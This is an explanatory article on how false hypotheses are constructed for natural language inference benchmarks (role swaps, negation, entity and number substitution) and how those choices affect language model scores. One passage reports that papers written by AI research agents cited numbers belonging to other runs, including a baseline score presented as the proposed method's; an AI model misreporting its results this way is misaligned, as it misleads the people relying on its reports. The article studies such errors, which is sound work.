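# How false hypotheses are built for inference benchmarks, and how they change the scores of language models

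## What is an inference benchmark, and why do its false examples have to be made?

Natural language inference (NLI), also called textual entailment, is the task of deciding whether a statement, the hypothesis, follows from a text, the premise. The premise, which the reader takes as given, can be anything from one sentence to a whole document. An inference benchmark is a collection of premise-hypothesis pairs with correct labels that researchers use to score language models. People make the same judgement when they check whether a summary is faithful to an article or whether a paper's data support its conclusion.

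The task took its present form in 2005, when the research network PASCAL ran a competition called Recognising Textual Entailment (RTE). Its organisers, Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini, deliberately defined entailment informally. In PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), they wrote that a premise entails a hypothesis if people would typically infer the hypothesis from the premise, using ordinary background knowledge. For example, a sentence about a visit to Peugeot's renovated car factory entails that Peugeot manufactures cars.

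Entailment in logic is stricter. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that "Tom is tall and thin" entails "Tom is tall" whatever "tall" and "thin" mean, whereas "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight" only once the meanings of the words are fixed. The RTE organisers also accepted inferences that are only very probable. One of their premises mentions a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal. They counted "died in 1993" as entailed, although the cardinal could in theory have died of his wounds a year later. But they still required that a reader be able to infer every part of the hypothesis.

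In an example from an imaginary biology paper, the premise is "Adding protein A to the cells halved the activity of protein B, and removing protein A restored it," and the hypothesis is "Protein A inhibits protein B." The hypothesis follows from the premise, so the pair is a positive; if it did not follow, the pair would be a negative.

### Contradicted or merely unsupported

A hypothesis can fail in two quite different ways. "Protein A activates protein B" conflicts with the premise, and the usual label for that is contradiction. "Protein A inhibits protein C" may well be true, but the premise contains nothing about protein C. The usual label for that is neutral, or "not enough information" in fact-checking datasets. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025), a paper on inference over clinical trials, gives strict definitions. With P for the premise and H for the hypothesis, they come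 to this:

- Entailment: H is true in every possible situation where P is true.
- Contradiction: H is false in every possible situation where P is true.
- Neutral: neither of these holds, so P leaves H open.

Many hypotheses make several assertions at once. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) explains how the label of the whole hypothesis depends on these parts. A hypothesis is entailed only if every part is entailed. It is a contradiction if the premise contradicts any part, and neutral if the premise contradicts no part but leaves at least one unsettled. Changing one detail is therefore enough to turn a positive example into a negative one, even if the rest of the hypothesis still holds.

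The RTE competition began with two labels and added the three-way scheme to its main task in 2008. In *The Fourth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, Giampiccolo, Dang and colleagues describe a test set of 1,000 pairs, 50% of them entailed, 35% unknown and 15% contradictions. One premise identifies Kuroyedov as the admiral in charge of the Russian navy when the submarine Kursk sank, which leaves "Kuroyedov caused the Kursk disaster" unknown. Another reports that lower food prices had pushed inflation down, which contradicts "Food prices are on the increase." In the two-way version of the task, both hypotheses are labelled "no entailment". Several later benchmarks also use a single negative label.

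Merging the labels hides which kind of failure a model can detect, and some kinds are harder to detect than others. In *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment*, Torres-Moreno, Hermosillo-Valadez and Reig-Alamillo (2026) built a small classifier that reached 83% accuracy on SICK, a corpus of sentence pairs with all three labels, and 96% on the part of SICK without neutral pairs. Some of that gap comes from having one fewer label to confuse. *ClaimDB* (2026), a benchmark of claims about large databases, tested 30 models and found that closed and open-source models both handled "not enough information" badly, but in opposite ways.

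The line between contradiction and neutral is hard to draw. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) gives a pair of sentences that each report the sinking of a boat, the first in the Pacific and the second in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same event and neutral if they may describe different ones. A scheme with only two labels, entailed and not entailed, avoids this problem because the second sentence doesn't follow from the first either way. But even two labels can leave doubt, since "A tourist visited New York" entails "A tourist visited the city" only if the city is New York. Such doubts are common enough to matter. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that 135 of 1,143 hand-labelled pairs of claims and evidence sentences had no determinable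 label unless one assumed that both texts referred to the same things.

### Where the examples come from

Positives can often be taken from existing documents, because people routinely write statements that follow from other text. *BioNLI* (Bastan, Surdeanu and Balasubramanian, 2022) uses abstracts of biomedical papers that end with a conclusion about how one molecule affects another. The conclusion becomes the hypothesis and the sentences before it become the premise. Experts wrote these conclusions and other scientists reviewed them, so *BioNLI* treats them as true without labelling them again, which gives it 13,489 positives. *DOCNLI* (Yin, Radev and Xiong, 2021) pairs news articles with summaries written by people. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (Keinan and Tsarfaty, 2026) does the same for Hebrew, and also uses a language model to merge questions with their known answers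 into statements that the source passage supports.

Nothing comparable exists for negatives. A paper reporting that protein A inhibits protein B does not list the conclusions its data fail to support. Bastan and colleagues write that negatives are "seldom explicit in publications". The RTE organisers did find some negatives by running fact-extraction systems on news articles and using the wrongly extracted facts, but such a collection holds only the mistakes those systems happened to make. Even with an unlimited supply, someone would have to choose which negatives to use, because endlessly many statements fail to follow from any premise and most are too remote from it to fool anyone.

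One solution is to pay people to write negatives. Bowman and colleagues did so for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), whose 570,152 pairs made it about a hundred times larger than its predecessors. They showed workers a photo's caption without the photo and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the scene, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions suggested "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". Tying both sentences to one scene also settled most doubts about whether they described the same event, as in the sinking-boat example.

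Workers on SNLI started with a label and wrote a sentence to fit it. This guarantees equal numbers of each label, and the labels were mostly sound. Four other people judged each of about 57,000 pairs, and the majority label matched the writer's intended label in 91.2% of them. But workers fall into habits when they have to write false sentences quickly, and these habits can reveal the label to a model that never sees the premise.

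Pairing a premise with a text from elsewhere takes less work. *SciNLI* (2022), a corpus of sentence pairs from scientific papers, fills its neutral class with randomly selected sentences from the same paper. A randomly selected sentence rarely follows from the premise, but it is often about something else, so a model can learn to detect a change of topic.

Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, measured how much damage this does. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model, on versions of a scientific fact-checking dataset that differed only in how the "not enough information" pairs were built. They then tested it on 54 claims paired with on-topic evidence that human annotators had confirmed was insufficient. When the "not enough information" pairs used unrelated passages, the model recognised 21.6% of the test cases as insufficient and labelled 57.4%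 as supported. When those pairs used near misses, which are passages that share many words with the claim without settling it, the model recognised 69.1%. The test is small, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. Keinan and Tsarfaty try to avoid the problem by drawing each neutral hypothesis from the most similar texts in other documents. They cap the similarity to exclude hypotheses that the premise might entail.

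The remaining method is to start from a true hypothesis and change it. This produces a contrastive negative, which keeps the topic and most of the wording of the original, so the label can no longer be guessed from the topic alone. For *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), human annotators wrote claims based on Wikipedia sentences and then mutated them in six ways: paraphrasing, negating, substituting something similar, substituting something dissimilar, making the claim more general, and making it more specific.

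Mutating a claim does not determine its label. A paraphrase of a true claim is still true, and a more specific claim may be false or just unsupported. SNLI set the label before the sentence was written, but FEVER reversed this order, and annotators who had not seen the source sentence labelled each claim after it was written. Under the guidelines, for instance, "Shakira is Canadian" was labelled "not enough information" when the evidence described her as a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships. Labelling claims separately is laborious (the dataset has 185,445), but a builder who skips this step risks mislabelled negatives, which are hypotheses labelled "not entailed" that do follow from the premise. Most annotators also struggled to negate a claim except by adding "not", and the team redesigned the interface to discourage this.

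More recent benchmark builders have used software to make the alterations. Yin and colleagues, for example, used programs to replace words, names or whole sentences in the true summaries.

### How the scores work

Suppose a two-label benchmark has 100 positives and 300 negatives, and a model produces these counts:

| | Model accepts | Model rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | 90 | 10 | 100 |
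| Negatives | 60 | 240 | 300 |

Five numbers summarise the table.

- Accuracy is the share of all pairs that the model labels correctly: (90 + 240) / 400 = 82.5%.
- The rejection rate is the share of negatives that it rejects: 240 / 300 = 80%. Papers often call this recall on the negative class.
- Recall, without further qualification, is the share of positives that it accepts: 90 / 100 = 90%.
- Precision is the share of accepted pairs that really are positives: 90 / 150 = 60%.
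- F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.72. Some papers compute an F1 for each label and report the average, called macro-F1.

None of these metrics is reliable on its own. A model that rejected every pair would have a perfect rejection rate and 75% accuracy, but a recall of zero. Precision, and therefore F1, also changes with the share of positives in the dataset, even if the model behaves identically on each kind of pair. A milder case of over-rejection appears in *When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), which reports accuracy on positives and negatives separately. On SciVer, a benchmark of claims about scientific charts, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rejected 92.5% of the negatives but accepted only 55.9% of the positives, so some of its rejection rate may reflect a general reluctance to accept claims.

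### Only the distinctions that the negatives require

Now suppose that the "model" in the table is a crude program. It accepts a hypothesis whenever both protein names in it also occur in the premise, and it ignores the verb. The 240 negatives it rejects are all of the type "Protein A inhibits protein C". The 60 it accepts are all of the type "Protein A activates protein B". (The ten positives it misses use an alternative name for one of the proteins.)

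If the builder had left out those 60 pairs, the same program would have scored 97% accuracy, a rejection rate of 100% and an F1 of 0.95. With only those 60 as negatives, its rejection rate would have been zero and its accuracy 56%. The program is equally unable to interpret verbs in all three cases. A benchmark tests only the distinctions needed to reject its negatives, and a builder who has to make the negatives chooses those distinctions.

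Liu and colleagues give a short proof that a benchmark can fail to distinguish a full check of a claim from a shortcut. Let a claim consist of assertions c₁, …, cₙ. A full check accepts the claim only if the evidence supports every assertion. A shortcut checks only c\*, the assertion that the evidence addresses most directly, and accepts or rejects the claim on that basis. Suppose that in every negative the evidence contradicts c\* and supports the rest. Then both procedures reject every negative, and both accept every positive, where the evidence supports everything. Their verdicts are identical on each item, so no metric computed from those verdicts can distinguish them. Real benchmarks only approximate this condition, but Liu and colleagues argue that the common recipe of flipping one number, reversing one trend or swapping one name comes close to it.

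The same problem can arise when nobody designs the negatives. Benchmarks for detecting fallacies usually have one class for arguments without a fallacy, and builders fill it with whatever is left over after labelling. A benchmark can't test whether a model judges reasoning or just recognises a type of argument unless this class includes sound arguments of the types that fallacies imitate, such as an appeal to a genuine expert in the right field. In *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026), two annotators checked 183 items from this class across four benchmarks and found three such arguments.

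## How does reversing a relation produce a false hypothesis, and when does it fail to?

Reversing a relation can mean swapping its two participants, swapping the premise with the hypothesis, or reversing the statement's polarity, which means turning a claim into its denial or its opposite. In the protein example, the three operations give these pairs:

| Operation | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
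| None (the positive) | Adding protein A to the cells halved the activity of protein B, and removing protein A restored it. | Protein A inhibits protein B. |
| Swap the participants | Unchanged | Protein B inhibits protein A. |
| Swap premise and hypothesis | Protein A inhibits protein B. | Adding protein A to the cells halved the activity of protein B, and removing protein A restored it. |
| Reverse the polarity | Unchanged | Protein A does not inhibit protein B. (Or: Protein A activates protein B.) |

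Swapping the participants, also called a role swap, tests whether a model distinguishes who does what to whom. Swapping premise and hypothesis tests whether its predictions depend on the direction of inference or only on whether the two texts are related. Reversing the polarity tests whether it accounts for "not" and opposites. A program can easily make all three changes while keeping most of the original words, but none of them guarantees a negative example.

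### Swapping the participants

Swapping the roles in a true statement makes it false for some relations but not for others. Here, aRb means "a stands in relation R to b".

- R is asymmetric if aRb always rules out bRa. "Is taller than" is asymmetric: if Ann is taller than Ben, Ben can't be taller than Ann. The swap always produces a falsehood.
- R is symmetric if aRb always implies bRa. "Is married to" is symmetric, so the swap changes nothing, and a builder who labels the result "not entailed" has made a mislabelled negative.
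- Many relations are neither. If protein A inhibits protein B, protein B may or may not inhibit protein A, so the swapped statement may be true.

The verb "inhibits" matters in practice because BioNLI swaps roles in conclusions about molecules. The premise in the table contains nothing about what protein B does to protein A, so "Protein B inhibits protein A" is neutral rather than a contradiction. With only two labels, it is still a sound negative, even if protein B does inhibit protein A in living cells. It would be mislabelled as a negative if the premise also reported the reverse effect, as an abstract about two mutually inhibiting proteins would.

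One safeguard is a list of relations that must not be reversed. Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026), in *XQDT*, train models to find mismatches between a text and a set of triples, each with a subject, a predicate and an object, such as (Marie Curie, birth place, Warsaw). The text serves as the premise and each triple as a hypothesis. To make incorrect triples, they replace one element or swap the subject with the object. They exclude symmetric predicates from the swap, including "sibling", "partner", "interacts with" and "shares border with".

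They then checked 180 of their synthetic examples by hand. The intended change was valid and correctly labelled in 169 of them (93.9%), and 154 (85.6%) had no additional unlabelled error. These totals include examples with omitted or extra information. Of the 60 examples aimed at incorrect triples, 57 had a valid, correctly labelled change and 53 had no additional unlabelled error. Those 60 include both swaps and replacements, so the error rate for swaps alone can't be calculated from these counts.

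*Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction* (2018) uses a similar filter on English sentences, leaving out verbs such as "meet" and "kiss". But it labels every remaining swap a contradiction, which is too strong for relations that can hold in both directions but don't have to. For example, "Ben helped Ann" doesn't contradict "Ann helped Ben".

A swap can also fail by being too obviously false. In one example from Efimov-Zhang and colleagues, the text describes a coffee shop called Wildwood with high prices, and the swap turns (Wildwood, price range, high) into (high, price range, Wildwood). A reader can tell that this is wrong without seeing the text. Similarly, *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction* turns "A woman is using a large umbrella" into "A woman is being used by a large umbrella". A hypothesis-only baseline, which never sees the premise, correctly classified 96% of such swaps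 after training on similar ones. When the swap exchanged the names of two people instead, a baseline trained in the same way classified only 16% correctly. That test had just 69 examples, but it suggests that a swap works best when both participants are of the same kind, such as two proteins.

Human judgements show how often word swaps leave the meaning intact. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) presents a dataset of sentence pairs that use nearly the same words and may or may not be paraphrases. Paraphrases mean the same thing, so each entails the other. A program sorted the words of a sentence by type, such as adjective or place name, then swapped words of the same type and used a language model to find the most natural result. For example, it turned "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?"

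Five people then judged each pair. They judged that only 67% of the swaps in questions from the website Quora changed the meaning, compared with 88% of those in Wikipedia sentences. Labelling every swap a negative would therefore have mislabelled about a third of the Quora pairs and an eighth of the Wikipedia pairs, even though the team had already removed nearly all the swaps that just turned "A and B" into "B and A".

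People don't always agree about symmetric relations either. In one pair, the first question was why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music, and the second swapped the centuries. "Different from" is symmetric, and Efimov-Zhang and colleagues exclude it, yet three of the five judges decided that the questions differed in meaning, possibly because a different century needs explaining in each. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues used only pairs on which at least four judges agreed.

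### How word-order swaps defeated earlier models

Researchers built these swaps because they suspected that models were comparing vocabulary instead of interpreting sentences. The standard training data, a large inference corpus called MNLI, encouraged this. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, searched MNLI for pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. They found 2,158 labelled as entailment and only 261 with another label. A model that always answered "entailed" for such pairs would be right about 89% of the time.

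The HANS test set was designed to expose models that assume a hypothesis follows when all its words appear in the premise. It contains 30,000 pairs generated from templates, and every hypothesis uses only words from its premise. In half the pairs the hypothesis follows, as "The actor advised the lawyer" follows from "The lawyer was advised by the actor". In the other half it doesn't, as "The lawyer visited the doctors" doesn't follow from "The doctors visited the lawyer". A third of the set tests reordered words like these. The rest tests hypotheses copied from an unbroken stretch of the premise, such as "The lawyer danced", which doesn't follow from "The senator near the lawyer danced".

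The templates avoid the umbrella problem because they combine only nouns and verbs that make plausible sentences even when the subject and object are swapped. McCoy and colleagues also used two labels instead of three because, if the judge helped the actor, the actor could have helped the judge too, even if most readers would assume not.

They tested four models that they had trained on MNLI, including BERT, then among the strongest language models. All four scored well on MNLI's own test set and correctly labeled nearly every HANS pair whose hypothesis followed from the premise. On the other half, whose hypotheses did not follow, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, while guessing would give 50%. BERT did a little better on some types, rejecting 39% of hypotheses like "The actor saw the doctor" when the premise was "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", but it rejected none of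 the hypotheses that simply swapped the subject and object.

Accuracy fell similarly on PAWS. A version of BERT trained on ordinary Quora question pairs labelled 90.5% of Quora's test pairs correctly, but only 33.5% of the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a program that called every pair a paraphrase would have done about as well. Most of Quora's own non-paraphrases are related questions with different wording, and a model can reject many of them without using word order, so the 90.5% was weak evidence that BERT could use it.

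After Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data, BERT's accuracy on PAWS rose to 85.0%, and its Quora score stayed the same. The accuracy of a much simpler model, which records which words occur but largely ignores their order, rose only from 29.0% to 30.0%. BERT could use word order, but its original training examples rarely required it to.

### Swapping the premise and the hypothesis

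"John shopped in IKEA" entails "John went to IKEA", but the reverse does not hold, because John may have gone there for another reason. *Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference* (2022) uses this example to explain why direction matters. A system that treats the two sentences as merely related could wrongly answer that John shopped in IKEA when the text says only that he went there.

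The operation yields a negative only if the entailment runs one way. "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge" entail each other, so swapping them produces a second positive. Wang, Sun and Xing (2018), in *What If We Simply Swap the Two Text Fragments?*, set out what should happen to each label. With P and H again for premise and hypothesis, → for "implies" and ¬ for "not":

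- Entailment (P → H) doesn't settle whether H → P.
- Contradiction (P → ¬H) is equivalent to H → ¬P, so a contradiction remains a contradiction.
- Neutral pairs remain neutral, according to their formal rule.

They concede that the rule for neutral pairs has exceptions. For example, "John went to IKEA" doesn't establish that "John shopped in IKEA", so the pair is neutral. But "John shopped in IKEA" entails "John went to IKEA", so reversing this negative pair produces a positive one.

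Wang and colleagues applied the swap to the test data of six models of the time. One of them, ESIM, recognised 86.1% of contradictions before the swap but only 70.1% afterwards, although the correct label hadn't changed. Another, trained to follow logical rules, labelled 85.4% of the entailed pairs as entailed before the swap and 86.0% afterwards, although many of them were no longer entailments. It seems to have learned that the sentences were related, but not which one implied the other.

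The swap is most useful when the two texts differ in a single verb or phrase. The Levy/Holt dataset consists of such pairs and includes the reverse of every question. *Smoothing Entailment Graphs with Language Models* (2022) uses a subset of 1,784 questions in which exactly one direction holds. The swap is much less informative when the premise is longer. In the protein example, the reversed hypothesis mentions cells and a halving of activity that its new premise lacks, so a model could reject it just by detecting the extra details. If the premise were a whole article, the reversed hypothesis would be an article, and a model could predict the label from its length alone.

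### Reversing the polarity

When a premise and hypothesis describe the same event, negation works like multiplying signs. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, assign +1 to an affirmative statement and −1 to a negated one, then multiply the two values. The hypothesis is true if the product is +1 and false if it is −1. Negating only the hypothesis therefore turns an entailment into a contradiction, and negating both statements restores the entailment. If the statements describe different events, the answer is "unknown" whatever their signs. For example, we cannot infer from "John did not visit Paris" whether John visited Rome.

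This rule assumes that "not" applies to the whole claim. The part of a sentence that a negation applies to is its scope, and when the scope is narrow, the main claim can still be true. The premise reports that protein B kept half its activity, so "Protein A does not completely inhibit protein B" follows from it. A builder would be wrong to label this hypothesis a negative because it contains "not".

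*Not another Negation Benchmark* (Truong, Cohn and colleagues, 2022) collects many constructions of this kind. "They saw not one but three dolphins" entails that they saw three dolphins. "Not for the first time, she felt utterly betrayed" entails that she felt betrayed. The position of "not" also matters. "She didn't promise to help him" leaves open whether she promised not to help him.

Truong and colleagues made the 258 pairs in their test set by editing sentences that contain narrow negation, and labelled them by hand. Adding or deleting a negation word was a poor guide to the label, since it accounted for 32% of the edits behind contradictions, 27% of those behind entailments and 33% of those behind neutral pairs. They chose their sentences for being tricky, so inserting "not" into ordinary text would produce a contradiction more often. Someone would still need to check what the "not"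 applies to.

The multiplication rule can also miss a contradiction. "No one visited Paris" makes "John visited Paris" false, but the rule returns "unknown" because the two sentences have different subjects. Doan and colleagues exclude such sentences from their design.

Two statements with opposite verbs can both be false. "Protein A activates protein B" and "Protein A inhibits protein B" can't both be true of the same effect under the same conditions, but neither is true if protein A has no effect. Replacing a true "inhibits" with "activates" therefore gives a false statement, but replacing a false "inhibits" may not give a true one. Negation avoids this problem, because "does not inhibit" is true whenever "inhibits" is false. Replacing a true "inhibits" with "activates" is only certain to give a false statement if the conditions stay the same, since a protein could inhibit another in one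 type of cell and activate it in a different type.

### Results for current models

Recent models handle roles well in plain sentences. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports near-perfect accuracy for most models when each relation has its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food." Accuracy was much lower when one sentence gave two subjects different verbs and a single shared object. Even large open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.7 regularly gave wrong answers about who did what. They recovered much of the lost accuracy when the object came first, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob". The facts are the same in every version, so the errors come from the sentence structure, and a role swap built on a simple sentence would not reveal them.

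Efimov-Zhang and colleagues also tested models on their incorrect triples. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which was only prompted, reached an F1 of 78.1 on one of their two datasets, while a small version of Google's Gemma 3 that they had trained on the task reached 92.3. Part of that gap may be because Gemma was trained on the labelling scheme, under which a triple with two wrong elements counts as omitted rather than incorrect. The score also combines swaps with replacements, so it is only indirect evidence of how well models handle roles.

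Negation has received more attention. Doan and colleagues gave models simple statements about people visiting places or handling objects. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, was nearly perfect at comparing the polarity of two statements, and still scored 98.9% when the prompt added two irrelevant statements. They also tested models on 155 groups of four sentence pairs based on natural text from MNLI. The four pairs in each group had a negation in neither sentence, only the first, only the second, or both. Qwen3-8B labelled 80.2% of the pairs correctly, but got all four right in only 54.8% of the groups. Phi-4 Mini, another small model, labelled 54.8% of the pairs correctly and got all four right in 18.1% of the groups. Scores on artificial sentences overstate how reliably these two models handle negation in ordinary prose.

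The wording of a negation can affect accuracy as much as its presence does. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) asked 29 models yes-or-no questions about inferences with words such as "probably" and "might". It expressed the same negation either with a prefix ("Is it incorrect that ...?") or with "not" ("Is it not correct that ...?"), and accuracy differed by up to 64 percentage points. Some of that difference may come from ordinary usage, because "Is it not correct that ...?" often invites the answer yes.

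Their other main result doesn't depend on negation. They scored each model by the lower of its accuracy on questions whose correct answer is yes and its accuracy on those whose correct answer is no. Only nine of the 29 models beat random guessing on this measure, and most of the others had a fixed preference for one answer, which inflates a model's rejection rate when that answer is "no".

Builders who negate only with "not" also leave out many other forms of negation. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) distinguish single words such as "not" from phrases such as "no longer" and from prefixes and suffixes, as in "uncomfortable" and "careless". On a set of questions about passages containing negation, the small model Llama 3.2 3B answered 60.5% correctly when the negation was a single word and 56.4% when it was a prefix or suffix.

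Other studies ask models to produce an answer instead of judging a hypothesis. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts such as "An animal that can fly is a" with negated versions. A model counted as correct if it preferred the right answer to the answer for the opposite prompt. Six open-weight models were right on 92–97% of the affirmative prompts but only 45–58% of the negated ones, roughly what guessing would give. Adding "not" shifted the models' preferences in the right direction at least 95% of the time, but usually not far enough to change the answer. When Zhou and colleagues disabled part of the models' later processing, accuracy on the negated prompts rose to 64–69%. The models had therefore processed the negation, but later steps had partly overridden it.

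Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found the same tendency in commercial models. They took questions a model had answered correctly, such as "What is the capital of Spain?", and asked the model for something that is not the answer. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model may treat the "not" as a mistake. Judging whether a negated hypothesis follows from a premise is a different task, so these rates don't apply to it directly.

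Training on the right kind of example can remove most of the difficulty of a particular test. Tan and Blanco trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on NMoNLI, a set of inference pairs with negation, where it scored 6.0%. When they instead trained such models on the training sets of NMoNLI and a similar benchmark, accuracy exceeded 99% on several of the test sets, which is too high to compare models usefully.

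## How are false hypotheses made by substituting or recombining parts?

Substitution replaces one part of a true hypothesis, such as a name, a number or a verb, and leaves the rest alone. Recombination joins parts of different true statements, or pairs a premise with a hypothesis that someone wrote for another premise. Either way the builder needs a source of spare parts, and that source affects the difficulty of the negative as much as the part replaced does. To show this, the protein example needs a longer premise:

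> Adding protein A to the cells halved the activity of protein B, and removing protein A restored it. Adding protein D had no effect on protein B but cut the activity of protein E by 80%.

| Part replaced | True hypothesis | Replacement from the premise | Replacement from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Protein A inhibits protein B. | Protein D inhibits protein B. | Protein C inhibits protein B. |
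| Number | Protein A cuts the activity of protein B by 50%. | Protein A cuts the activity of protein B by 80%. | Protein A cuts the activity of protein B by 30%. |
| Predicate | Protein A affects protein B. | Protein A has no effect on protein B. | Protein A activates protein B. |
| Whole sentence | Protein A inhibits protein B. | None (a sentence copied from the premise would be true) | Protein F repairs damaged DNA. |

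The word "activates" in the last column could come from a lexical database, which records how word meanings are related. The DNA sentence would come from another document.

### Replacing an entity

*Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) trained a model to check summaries against articles. A program made the negative examples by swapping names, numbers or pronouns in sentences from an article. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) calls such methods "entity-centric".

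*CLIFF* (2021), another paper on summaries, takes each replacement from the article and requires it to be the same type as what it replaces. In its example, an owl found in Flintshire becomes an owl found in Bettisfield, another place named in the article. The swap imitates a common mistake, since over 55% of the errors in which summarising models misused an article's own content involved names.

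The earlier program, which only checks that the protein names occur in the premise, would reject "Protein C inhibits protein B" but accept "Protein D inhibits protein B", because the premise mentions D but not C. To reject the hypothesis about D, a model has to work out from the premise how D and B are related. As with role swaps, the substitute must be the same type of thing as the part it replaces. Otherwise a model can reject the hypothesis without the premise, as with "80% inhibits protein B".

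Bastan and colleagues made both kinds of negative for BioNLI. A language model that they trained on the dataset rejected 99% of the negatives with an outside entity, but only about half of those with an entity from the premise. The second figure is based on just 15 test examples, compared with 1,524 for the first. There were so few because the program, which made every change it could to each of 2,000 test conclusions, rarely found a suitable replacement in the premise.

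Outside entities can be hard to reject, though. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested seven models, including Gemini 3 Flash, on 3,396 claims about decisions of New York's highest court. On average, the models correctly labelled 91% of claims in which a name had been replaced with another from the same decision, but 72% of claims that mentioned a relevant precedent the decision never cites. A simple search for the precedent's name would have shown that it was missing from the decision.

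Part of that gap comes from one weak model, Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 24% on the invented citations. Without it, the averages would be about 93% and 83%. The three-label scheme also contributes, because a model that called an invented citation "refuted" instead of "not found" was marked wrong even though it had rejected the claim. But the models also accepted more of these claims. Across all types of "not found" claim, they labelled 15.4% as supported, compared with 4.3% of the refuted claims. Bastan and colleagues had trained their model on negatives with missing names, so it could learn to look for missing names. The seven models in the legal test had no such training, and Demir and Canbaz found signs that the models relied on general knowledge of the law instead.

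A replacement also has to be plausible. Modarressi, Köksal and Schütze (2024), in *Consistent Document-Level Relation Extraction via Counterfactuals*, give "Obama was born in Panthera leo" (the scientific name for the lion) as an example of an implausible one. They replace entities throughout a document, which changes the premise instead of the hypothesis, but their precautions would work for hypotheses too. The new entity must have the same type as the old one, take part in similar relations and occur in similar contexts. Its name must also be different enough from the old one, because replacing "United States" with "U.S." still refers to the same country. They judged 45 of 50 sampled relations plausible after the replacement.

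Replacing a term with another of the same type does little to ensure that the false hypothesis is plausible. *PlainQAFact* (2025), which gives a language model a list of substitutions to carry out, suggests replacing SARS-CoV-2 with canine adenovirus. Both are viruses, but even without checking a source, a reader would doubt that a dog virus had infected 59 million people.

Whether the new statement is false depends on the relation. A person has only one birthplace, so replacing the correct city with another always makes the statement false. But a protein can inhibit many others, so "Protein A inhibits protein E" may well be true. It is a valid negative example only because the premise neither implies it nor rules it out. *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (2018) handles this by listing the relation types for which a different entity is assumed to produce a contradiction.

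The fact-checking dataset *HoVer* (2020) never replaces an entity that is the title of a document needed to check the claim, so checking the altered claim still requires the same evidence.

### Replacing a number

A program that only checks whether each part of the hypothesis appears in the premise will also miss a number taken from the wrong place in the premise. Real errors are often of this kind. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, compared papers written by AI research agents with the result files the agents had produced. Among the numerical claims they labelled by hand, 53 had no proper support. In 47 of these, the number appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. In one paper, the score of 0.9992 reported for the proposed method actually belonged to the baseline that the method was meant to beat.

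A program that only checked whether each number appeared in the files accepted 87–95% of the unsupported claims. A benchmark whose false numbers never appear in the premise would therefore leave out the most common kind of error in this sample.

In *MedFabric*, Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of substitution by having a language model change a single detail in medical answers, such as changing a threshold from 60 to 50 or replacing the signalling protein TNF-α with IL-6. A detector that could consult the evidence caught 76.5% of the changed numbers and 66.2% of the changed entities. It caught 82.4% of reversed directions, such as "higher" changed to "lower", but that figure comes from very few examples. Reversed negations were the hardest to catch, at 58.8%.

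Kwok and colleagues explain the result for numbers by pointing out that a dose either appears in the evidence or doesn't. If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when the false number also appears in the evidence.

Changing a number after "more than" or "fewer than" can produce a claim that still follows from the original. *PlainQAFact* gives the example of changing "infected more than 59 million people" to "infected more than 64 million people". The original doesn't establish the new claim, so this is a valid negative. But the instruction only asks for a different number, so it would also allow "more than 50 million", which follows from the original. A builder therefore has to raise the number after "more than" and lower it after "fewer than".

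### Replacing a predicate or a whole sentence

WordNet, the most widely used lexical database, groups English words by meaning and records which are more specific than others. A more specific word is called a hyponym and a more general one a hypernym. For example, "drive" is a hyponym of "go".

Replacing a word with a hypernym, a more general term, keeps an ordinary affirmative sentence true. If a vet treated a dog, the vet treated an animal. *PlainQAFact* nevertheless includes "dog" to "animal" among its changes, and a builder who labelled the result "not entailed" would usually be wrong. Negation reverses the direction of entailment. "No dog was infected" doesn't entail "No animal was infected", because a cat may have been.

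Replacing a word with a random one is unlikely to produce a true sentence by accident, but the result is often strange. For *This is not a Dataset*, García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023) generated sentences from WordNet relations and made some of them false with random replacements. For example, "Bills may be part of birds" became a sentence about bills and human bodies. The sentences test general knowledge because they have no premise, but the method would also work for hypotheses.

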